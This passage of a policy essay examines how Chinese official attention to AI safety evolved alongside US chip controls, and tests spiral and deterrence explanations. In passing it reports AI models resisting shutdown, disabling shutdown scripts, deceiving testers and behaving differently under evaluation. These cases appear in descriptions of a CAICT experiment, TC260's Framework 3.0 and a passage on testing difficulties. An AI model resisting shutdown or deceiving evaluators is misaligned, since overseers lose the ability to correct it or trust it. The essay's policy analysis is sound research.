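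The 3,477 central-government pairs from the Xi years are more informative. About 85% were unrelated. The later document broadened the earlier policy in 7.6% of pairs, continued it in 6.9% and narrowed it in only 0.1%. So central AI policy has expanded and almost never narrowed. But "broadened" covers more money and wider coverage as well as stricter duties, so a new subsidy and a new safety test get the same label. The Xi period also starts in 2013, so these figures can't show whether anything changed in October 2022. The labels are also hard to apply. In the 20 cases where two expert coders both judged that a later directive continued, broadened or narrowed an earlier one, they chose the same label in only 7.

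A better approach is to follow documents that the same body issues in the same format at regular intervals. Three such series are relevant to AI safety: TC260's frameworks, the premier's annual work report and the Five-Year Plan. Attention rises in all three. The 2026 work report called for "improving AI governance", the first time such language had appeared there. The previous Five-Year Plan referred to AI safety only briefly, while the 2026 plan discusses it in several sections. Concordia AI's headline says AI safety entered the plan "for the first time" in 2026, but its text notes the earlier reference. Each series has very few data points, and mentions can increase simply because a document is longer. Still, the rise in all three is the best numerical evidence that attention grew.

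### How *anquan* misleads a word count

A count of the word *anquan* can't show whether officials mean runaway AI or one of the word's older senses. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure its meaning from its neighbours in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They slid a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which words fell inside it together. They then scored each pair by

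NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

where p is the share of windows that contain a word or a pair. The score is 0 if two words meet only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they never appear apart.

In Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability" (0.242). The closest neighbour of "safety" was "robustness" (0.383) in American texts and "health" (0.517) in European ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* in practice means maintaining social order.

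Their figures don't support so strong a claim. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, 128 of which also contain *anquan*. But *anquan* appears in 2,294 windows, and only about 6% of those contain "stability". "Grading", as in grading risks, appears near *anquan* more often (191 windows) but scores lower because it also appears elsewhere. The formula gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear near *anquan*. If the window moved one word at a time, each use of a word would fall in 15 windows, and the finding about "stability" would rest on roughly nine uses of it.

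The study is more convincing about the rest of the vocabulary. The most influential terms in the Chinese network concern generated content and its labelling, which matches what China's binding rules cover.

### How collected quotations mislead

Advocates usually make their case with quotations. The 13 October 2026 version of MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* has thirteen entries, many of them striking. Five come from scholars or CnAISDA rather than the state or the party. None of the thirteen contains a grievance clause, although at least four of the official texts quoted in the memo do: Zhang's 2023 speech, the Initiative, Framework 3.0 and Xi's Shanghai speech.

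The memo's stated purpose is to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, and it can mislead readers who use it to judge a trend. By their main dates, five entries are from 2023, one from 2024, four from 2025 and three from 2026, so a reader who counted them would think Chinese concern had peaked in 2023.

More surprisingly, the selection weakens MIRI's own case, because the memo leaves out the Third Plenum decision, the April 2025 Politburo session and the Five-Year Plan, which are the highest-ranking domestic texts on the subject. Phrases such as "institute oversight systems" are duller to quote than the image of a runaway wild horse, but unlike that image, they bind officials.

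*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) used a more systematic method but had the same bias. Its researchers searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐), and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They said they were not trying to describe the debate over how likely those risks are.

Such searches miss people who considered the danger and were not very worried. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. A single document can also contain quotations that support both sides. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote that attention around the world had moved from broad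 risks to the safety problems that hold back industry. Later in the same document, it described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests.

### The 90 days after each American move

Another way to look for a pattern is to list the safety texts that followed each change in the chip rules within 90 days.

| US move | Direction | Chinese safety texts in the next 90 days |
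|---|---|---|
| First controls, October 2022 | Tighter | Paper on AI ethics; rules on deepfakes |
| Controls widened, October 2023 | Tighter | Global AI Governance Initiative; Bletchley Declaration |
| Small update and Huawei licences, April and May 2024 | Tighter | Third Plenum decision |
| Memory and chipmaking tools, December 2024; diffusion rule, January 2025 | Tighter | Ding Xuexiang at Davos; TC260's standards plan; national emergency plan; launch of CnAISDA |
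| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Tighter | Politburo session on AI; white paper on national security |
| Diffusion rule withdrawn, May 2025; H20 reopened, July 2025 | Looser | Action Plan; Framework 2.0; TC260's emergency guidelines; Ma at the Security Council |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 and January 2026 | Looser | Politburo session on future industries; Five-Year Plan |
| Rented chips restricted, November 2026 | Tighter | Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, with the 90 days still running |

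Chinese officials never went quiet about AI safety after a tightening. That rules out the crudest prediction, that each new control would silence them.

This rules out little else, because Chinese officials didn't go quiet after the US loosened its chip rules either. The 90-day windows are also too close together. They cover about half of all days between October 2022 and early December 2026, and every day from 2 December 2024 to mid-October 2025. Seven of the twelve texts in the first table fall inside a window, about what one would expect if officials paid no attention to the rules. Doubling the windows to 180 days would cover about three-quarters of the period and make most texts look like responses.

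Officials also published many of the texts on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the Commerce Department was doing, and drafted the longer ones well in advance.

The strongest official language on frontier risk appeared outside the 90-day windows. Zhang's reference to a stop button, Xi's speech on loss of control and Framework 3.0's account of models resisting shutdown all came at least five months after the latest change in the chip rules, so a new American move didn't prompt them. They could still be a slow reaction to the controls as a whole, which a 90-day comparison couldn't detect.

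### How far the words became rules

In February 2025 the government issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the plan lists AI *anquan* with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. They infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. That may be right, but the list also includes network data security, and a data leak is not a catastrophe on the scale of an earthquake.

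TC260 turned part of this into guidelines for companies that September. They sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and set out how companies should prepare, respond and notify regulators. The newsletter's example of the top level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. The guidelines don't clearly cover an AI system that escapes its operators' control, although companies could report one through the same channels.

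The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, for the first time since it took effect in 2017. Under a new Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring. This is the highest legal rank that AI safety has reached in China, but the article sits in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and according to *AI Safety in China* it creates no new obligations for developers.

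The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AI thirty times. It repeats Xi's 2025 language on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system. The only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Concern about jobs is more visible and comes up repeatedly. The plan also calls for "exploring pathways" to general AI. Five-Year Plans shape budgets and careers, so ministries will take some action on AI risk by 2030, but the plan gives them no reason to start with loss of control.

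A general AI law would settle much of this, but it has stalled. In March 2026 the legislature's leadership again promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in nearly the same wording as a year earlier, though AI now had its own sentence. Concordia AI expected officials to keep adding provisions to existing laws instead.

Rules on agents are moving faster. In spring 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, and TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for the year. TC260 has since published a 90-page study of the risks. The mandatory standard that the authorities had commissioned by August would be a more significant step.

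Regulators have meanwhile finished binding rules on AI companions, which ban virtual partners and family members for minors (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The final version strengthened child protection but dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet, much as the final rules on generative AI had in 2023.

China has many binding rules on AI in general. Liu and Yang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, studied governance texts from 2017 to 2024 on data, algorithms and computing power, and found that hard regulation dominated while softer tools were lacking. For frontier risk, softer tools dominate and binding rules are lacking. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Chinese developers face no such duty, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues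 were still recommending one.

### The argument that safety means censorship

Alex Colville of the China Media Project would say this gap is no accident. In July 2025 Colville objected to a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. Colville criticised, among others, Singer, who had found a "surprising consensus" among developers in the two countries, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that China "cares about the same safety risks as us".

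Colville cites the CAC's standard for generative AI, with its bank of 2,000 test questions. Sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standard, show what the testers look for. For example, a model should recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that public artwork can be a form of terrorism. When Colville's group asked Zhipu's chatbot about democratisation in Taiwan, the chatbot replied that there was no such thing. Companies must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it. Colville adds that some researchers list helping an authoritarian government shape public opinion as a catastrophic AI risk.

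Zhang, Kodama and colleagues offer the best reply. They concede that current rules mainly target content and ordinary security, but they think, as Ng did in 2024, that regulators could extend the existing procedures for testing, monitoring and emergency response to more severe dangers.

Colville is right about the rules that companies have to follow. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security addressed current harms and left out emerging frontier risks. But the argument no longer covers everything officials mean by AI safety. Colville was writing before Framework 2.0, and the party's censorship needs would not explain why TC260 later described models that disable their own shutdown scripts.

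The reply has a weakness too, because a procedure designed for political content may not work well for catastrophic risks. A company can ask its chatbot 2,000 questions to show that it gives the approved answer on Taiwan. Finding out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, requires specialists, time and access to the model's internals. Regulators would have to build that capacity, and according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Chinese work on catastrophic risk was still at a very early stage in late 2025.

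## What explains the pattern and what it shows about reactivity

Official attention to AI safety rose over four years in which the United States tightened its chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again. American pressure is one possible cause. Others are advances and accidents in AI itself, swings in Chinese confidence, an effort to gain standing among developing countries, and persuasion by Chinese scientists. All of these could have contributed, so it helps to ask which texts each one explains.

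### US pressure

Chinese safety texts followed both tightening and loosening by the US, and the strongest ones came at least five months after the latest change in the chip rules. If American pressure had driven the language, it should have changed soon after American moves, and differently after a tightening than after a loosening.

China's complaints and industrial policy track the chip controls much more closely than its language on AI safety does. Diplomats objected to "malicious obstruction" within weeks of the first controls, and the Politburo ordered work on high-end chips eleven days after the H20 decision. The fastest response was to the latest rule. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington restricted rented chips, Beijing condemned the rule as "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations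 Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Two days later Xi asked Trump for more coordination on AI risk, with no visible change from what he had said about AI before the rule.

Washington also influenced Beijing by example. Singer and colleagues found that leading Chinese experts became keener to set up an AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adds that China's AI policy community has no trouble adapting good American ideas. The spiral and deterrence models leave out this kind of reactivity because they explain only how a state responds when a rival frightens or restrains it.

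Imitation of Washington doesn't explain the trend either. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. If Beijing had been copying Washington, its interest in AI safety should have faded that spring, but Xi instead warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks.

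### Advances and accidents in AI

If AI itself caused the changes in official language, that language should follow new capabilities and become more specific as systems do more alarming things. TC260's frameworks fit this very well, since they went from describing a hypothetical AI that seeks power to listing reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts and deceived testers.

AI agents are a clearer example. In early 2026, the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, "drove a surge" in official attention to agent safety, according to Concordia AI. Several agencies issued warnings, started work on standards and assessed the cloud platforms that hosted it. The United States had just loosened its export rules on the H200 chip, but the fact that Chinese citizens were installing OpenClaw is enough to explain the regulators' concern.

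AI advances can also influence both governments at once. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes how members of the Trump administration began to see a case for some regulation after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. The following month Bessent said that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". Mythos is at least as likely a cause of the talks as the January loosening of chip policy, so chip policy alone may not explain them.

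Some texts don't fit the pattern. The science ministry's experts asked for human control in 2021, before ChatGPT. The CAC wrote its 2023 rules in direct response to generative AI but included nothing on frontier risk. Drafters dropped the human control clause from the 2025 Action Plan while models were improving quickly, and Chen Yixin's essay left out runaway AI two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Even a large-model benchmark that the authorities began building in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

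AI has advanced so steadily since 2022 that every Chinese official text follows some advance, which means the sequence alone doesn't show that drafters were reacting to one. The evidence is persuasive only where they described a particular behaviour soon after it appeared, as they did in Framework 3.0.

### The Carnegie account of cycles

The Carnegie Endowment's history explains Chinese AI policy by how strong China's leaders feel. When they think China is technologically behind, they treat AI as a source of growth and loosen the rules. When they feel strong, they tighten the rules, mainly to protect the party's control over information. Economic growth matters too, because a government can more easily burden companies when it is high. The history divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

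| Period | How Chinese AI looked to leaders | Economy | Leading agency | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Science ministry | Heavy investment, very few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, ahead in some areas | 2.3% growth in 2020, then 8.4% | CAC | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes; action against big technology companies |
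| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, then 5.4% | CAC and the economic planning commission | Softer rules on generative AI; general AI law delayed |
| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | At the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Not yet clear | Labelling rules and closer supervision, but also a push to use AI everywhere |

From 2017, officials wanted investment in AI above all. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Leaders thought of AI as a set of applications, such as speech recognition and surveillance, and saw little reason to restrain it.

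By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed China had caught up. Regulators then cracked down on the technology industry. They halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC drew up its rules on algorithms and deepfakes in this climate.

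ChatGPT and the chip controls ended that confidence, and the softer rules of 2023 followed. DeepSeek's R1 restored much of it in early 2025, and some of the old restrictions returned. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening its investors, and some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports. But venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025, which gave officials a reason to regulate other AI companies lightly.

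The account predicts binding rules quite well, and it fits the loosening of 2023 better than any rival explanation. Xiaomeng Lu makes a similar argument, that safety became urgent once Chinese models neared the frontier. Events since the account's publication also mostly fit it. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites a report that describes a move from technological development alone towards practical use and "comprehensive regulation".

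Officials' confidence in China's AI position seems to affect regulation more than economic growth does. They were tightening regulation in the third quarter of 2026, even though the economy grew 4.5%, less than in 2023. In the years after 2017, growth was healthy, but officials still regulated lightly while they thought China was behind.

The Carnegie account is much worse at explaining official language. In the years when China felt behind, officials warned about AI more often, even as they regulated it more gently. Ambassador Zhang's remark about a stop button, the Third Plenum's order and TC260's first framework all date from those years. If the account were right, we would expect officials to have played down the dangers of a technology they were desperate to develop.

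Tighter rules also do not necessarily address frontier risk. The 2026 enforcement drive, for example, concerned labels on AI-generated content and sector-specific rules. Industry gets concessions even when officials feel strong, as it did in the final rules on AI companions.

The Carnegie history itself suggests another reason for the earlier easing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Taiwan threatens the party much less than a viral post does. The CAC also became more confident that it could control what chatbots produced, and the number of generative AI services it registered rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Regulators might therefore have relaxed even if China had been ahead. The theory also rests on only four periods, and its two causes can now have opposite effects, so it could fit almost anything Beijing does next.

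### How chip controls could delay Chinese safety rules

If the Carnegie account is right, US chip controls could delay Chinese safety rules. On that account, the controls make Chinese leaders feel behind, which leads them to loosen the rules on AI companies or put off new ones. That would be awkward for Washington, because American officials have defended the controls partly by pointing to the dangers of advanced AI.

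The important factor is how far behind Chinese leaders *think* they are. The 2022 controls had little effect at first, but nobody in Beijing could have known that when Washington announced them. A control that frightens officials without slowing developers much is the worst case for safety, because powerful models would arrive on schedule, before the rules for them were ready.

Defenders of the controls can reasonably answer that if the controls slow Chinese AI, they also delay the dangerous models, and a year's delay to both the models and the rules may do no harm. The duties that the CAC relaxed in 2023 had nothing to do with frontier risk. The controls also haven't kept Beijing feeling weak. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that shortages of computing power were real but that the Chinese industry was working around them.

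Selling China more chips wouldn't necessarily bring better safety rules, either. When officials last felt strong, from 2020 to 2022, they used that confidence to control content and punish technology companies, and they might do so again.

Chinese leaders may also be wrong about the trade-off between regulation and innovation. Sheehan argues that China introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. If so, officials could adopt frontier safety rules without slowing it much, even while they feel behind, and persuading them of this might do more good than any change to the chip controls.

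### Standing among developing countries

If a government talks about safety to win over other countries, we would expect it to do so mostly in front of foreign audiences, combine the subject with offers of help, and drop whatever its partners dislike. Chinese AI diplomacy fits this description fairly well, from the equal rights clause of the 2023 Initiative to the founding of WAICO.

Documents from July 2026 make the aim fairly plain. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, Johanna Costigan quotes the economic planners' promise of "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". The CAC's initiative on agents had a section on respecting different models of governance. Costigan thought American policymakers would dismiss such lines but were not the intended audience. Cheap models also help. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes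 Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while it talked to Washington.

Concern for international standing can influence which dangers officials mention. A white paper described by Concordia AI seems to be the first document released directly by the central government to highlight the risk of AI helping to make chemical weapons. The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats don't mention AI. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to China's leadership of a workshop on AI and chemical safety at the global chemical weapons watchdog.

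But the desire for standing abroad can't explain the main trend, since attention to safety rose most clearly in texts for Chinese officials and engineers, and foreign governments gain nothing from a clause in a plenum decision. This motive may even reduce attention to frontier safety. Many developing countries want access to AI more than warnings about it, which could be why the Action Plan expanded the offers of training and infrastructure and left out human control. The desire for standing therefore explains the dips in safety language in diplomatic texts better than it explains the overall rise.

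Fear of exclusion is a related motive. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) cites Chinese officials' repeated worry about being cut out of international governance as one reason to doubt that endorsing the Bletchley Declaration proved sincere concern about AI safety. That fear would explain the endorsement and CnAISDA's English-only website, but like China's efforts to win over developing countries, it does little to explain domestic texts.

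### Persuasion by Chinese scientists

If scientists persuaded the leadership, their ideas should appear in official texts after a delay, starting with texts from the bodies they advise. The best example is the phrase about keeping AI always under human control, which a committee chaired by Xue Lan introduced two years before Xi adopted it.

The scientists had been warning publicly about the dangers of AI. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence international statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 4 July 2024, eleven days before the plenum opened, Andrew Yao told the Shanghai conference that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues see the 2025 Politburo readout as a sign that these scientists may be influencing the leadership.

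Yet the best-documented case of experts changing an AI rule is the loosening of the 2023 measures on generative AI. Officials listened to scholars who told them the draft would hurt the industry. It is less clear that they listen when scholars ask for something industry would dislike. Yao, Xue and their Western co-authors wanted large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and no Chinese rule requires anything similar.

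ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan about how China governs frontier AI. Regulators depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", and don't require developers to attack their own models regularly to find weaknesses. The researchers have apparently persuaded officials to share their concerns and to trust them.

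Scientists' persuasion also can't explain the timing by itself. Yao and Gao Wen warned of the dangers in 2020 and 2021, but party leaders gave them little visible attention until ChatGPT was released. Most likely the scientists supplied the ideas and vocabulary, and advances in AI gave officials a reason to use them.

Together these two causes explain the rise in frontier-risk language much better than American pressure does. Binding rules seem to depend more on how confident leaders feel, and diplomatic language more on whom they want to win over. American pressure shows up most clearly in complaints and in the drive for Chinese chips.

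### The two models on volume, content and conduct

Neither model explains how much safety language officials produced. Each predicts less of it after one kind of American move, but officials produced plenty after both kinds.

As the spiral model predicts, the complaints in official Chinese texts grew harsher after October 2022 and described the chip controls more and more closely. But they did not reliably soften when Washington loosened the rules. Complaints were almost absent from the July 2025 Action Plan, mild in Xi's Shanghai speech, and blunt in both Framework 3.0 and Chen Yixin's essay. The deterrence model predicts that complaints will multiply after concessions, which fits the two blunt texts, from September 2026, but not the two milder ones. The intended audience predicts the tone of these four texts better than either model, since the milder ones were addressed to foreigners.

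China's conduct is evidence against the simple spiral model, since it attended the talks at Bletchley, Geneva and Shenzhen soon after the United States tightened controls. The Seoul AI summit in May 2024 is a possible exception that has had little attention. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that China did not join the governments' statement there. Washington had revoked the licences of Huawei's suppliers earlier that month, so this may have been a protest. But Chinese diplomats also met the Americans in Geneva that month, and a protest about chips would have made more sense there than at a summit hosted by South Korea.

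Beijing's conduct after the chip controls were loosened in January 2026 fits the spiral model better than the deterrence model. By September the two governments were talking again, and Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The deterrence model predicts that Beijing would first have demanded further concessions on chips, but there is no public sign that it did. However, Mythos had changed American minds in the meantime, and Washington was the side asking for talks.

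### The best case for each model

The spiral model is easier to defend as a claim about trust than as a claim about how much Chinese officials say about AI safety. Since American officials began using the dangers of AI to justify chip controls, Chinese officials have had reason to suspect that anyone who calls for AI safety wants to hold China back. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argues that Beijing already takes the risks seriously, and that the real challenge is to convince its officials that safety "is not another name for holding China back". The foreign ministry's cold reply to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that month is what one would expect if officials had come to suspect this.

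There is also evidence that hostility reinforces itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to China's 2017 plan for world leadership, and argues that the idea of a race has since distorted the debate in both countries. Chip controls then strengthened the case in China for open models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes at least seven Chinese developers of powerful open models as part of a "serious and growing threat" to American security, which supports the case for more controls.

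The spiral is real in trade and technology but has not spread far into views about AI risk. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, leaving out international declarations to capture what each side tells its own people. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, after eighteen months of controls. The evidence is limited because many of the documents came from companies and the areas of strongest agreement included fairly ordinary matters such as transparency. Still, if the controls had driven the two sides apart on AI risk as a whole, one would expect less agreement.

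The deterrence model's defenders can argue that firmness did no harm. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Chinese side wanted the export controls lifted at Geneva, and Washington rejected any trade of "chips for safety". Six months later Xi agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons anyway. Chinese laboratories also later built their own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the Shanghai AI Lab's results similar to his company's. When Washington made concessions on the H20 and H200, China responded with blunt complaints and a customs blockade.

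These are good reasons not to trade chips for safety commitments. Sheehan, who also opposes such a bargain, argues that a half-hearted concession to another country would not make AI systems safer. But these reasons don't show that US firmness made China more careful. Deterrence requires a demand, and Washington never told Beijing that it would lose chips unless it regulated frontier AI. China's blocking of H200 chips also fits the deterrence explanation poorly, because a greedy state normally takes a concession it has won. Refusing the chips looks more like fear of depending on a supplier that might cut China off again.

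Neither model explains much of the record on AI safety. The spiral model does describe the damage to trust and the push for self-reliance. As the deterrence case holds, refusing to trade chips for safety did not stop China from cooperating, but that is also compatible with the spiral model.

### What cheap words and costly acts should change

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much the Chinese record should move someone who can't decide between the models. Suppose this person gives a 50% chance each to the spiral view of China (S) and the deterrence view (D). After some evidence E, the probability of the spiral view is

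P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | D) P(D)]

The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The costly act is a binding law that requires Chinese developers to test frontier models for severe risks and delay the release of any that fail.

| Evidence | Chance if S is true | Chance if D is true | Probability of S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| More official speeches about AI safety | 80% | 70% | 53% |
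| The binding law | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| More speeches but no such law | 56% | 66.5% | 46% |

More speeches raise the undecided person's probability by three percentage points, because a government of either kind would probably give them. The law raises it by 36 points, because an ambitious government would rarely accept the burden. Ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as the speeches would raise the probability to 79%, but ten speeches that repeat Xi's formula on human control are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

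In the last row, which is closest to the present position, the speeches and the missing law are assumed to be independent once one knows which kind of state China is. With these numbers, four years of warnings without a law make the spiral view slightly less likely, though hardly enough to matter.

The result for the law assumes that an ambitious government would have only a 5% chance of passing it. That may be too low, because such a government could also be afraid of AI. If the chance were 20%, the probability of the spiral view would rise only to 60%. An act that requires sacrifice is therefore excellent evidence that Beijing is sincerely worried about AI, but weaker evidence about whether American pressure frightens or restrains it.

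*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such an act might be adopting binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk. It argues that American leaders will not take Premier Li Qiang's speeches seriously while all of China's frontier companies have worse safety practices than even xAI. In late 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul summit's voluntary safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

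Beijing could use the incident channel to report a Chinese failure, which would mean accepting some harm to its own interests. Such a report would require officials who can evaluate models and have the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without them, an endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

### What would have happened without the controls

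Nobody knows what Chinese officials would have said about AI safety if Washington had never restricted chips, so the rise in attention does not show that the controls did no harm. ChatGPT, the scientists and the spread of agents would probably have increased attention anyway. Without the controls, it might have increased faster, with a binding law by 2025 and regular talks after Geneva. It might also have increased more slowly, if plentiful chips had made Chinese leaders complacent or if Washington's alarm helped convince them that AI was dangerous.

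Other countries are poor substitutes for the missing case, a China that had seen ChatGPT but faced no chip controls. Many governments paid more attention to AI safety after ChatGPT, as the Bletchley Declaration shows, but none of them combined China's political system with an AI industry near the frontier. China before October 2022 is also a poor comparison, because ChatGPT had not yet been released.

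The easing of US chip controls in 2025 and 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment on whether the controls affect what Chinese officials say about AI safety. But Washington allowed sales of only particular chips and kept most of the controls, and Chinese officials had good reason to expect another reversal. A lack of response to a partial and possibly temporary concession is weak evidence of how they would respond if the controls ended.

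Some harm, such as the push towards open models or the obstacles to joint safety research, would not appear in official language. That harm could be serious even if Chinese speeches about safety became steadily stronger.

China's planned AI safety standards may offer a better test of how chip controls affect its safety rules. On 4 November 2026, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that China was preparing broad safety standards, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. Officials gave no timetable. Washington restricted rented chips twelve days later, so the plan cannot have been a response to that rule. If regulators weaken or postpone the standards and cite the shortage of computing power, that would be the best evidence so far that chip controls delay Chinese safety rules. If they finish the standards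 and make them binding, the controls will at least not have prevented that.
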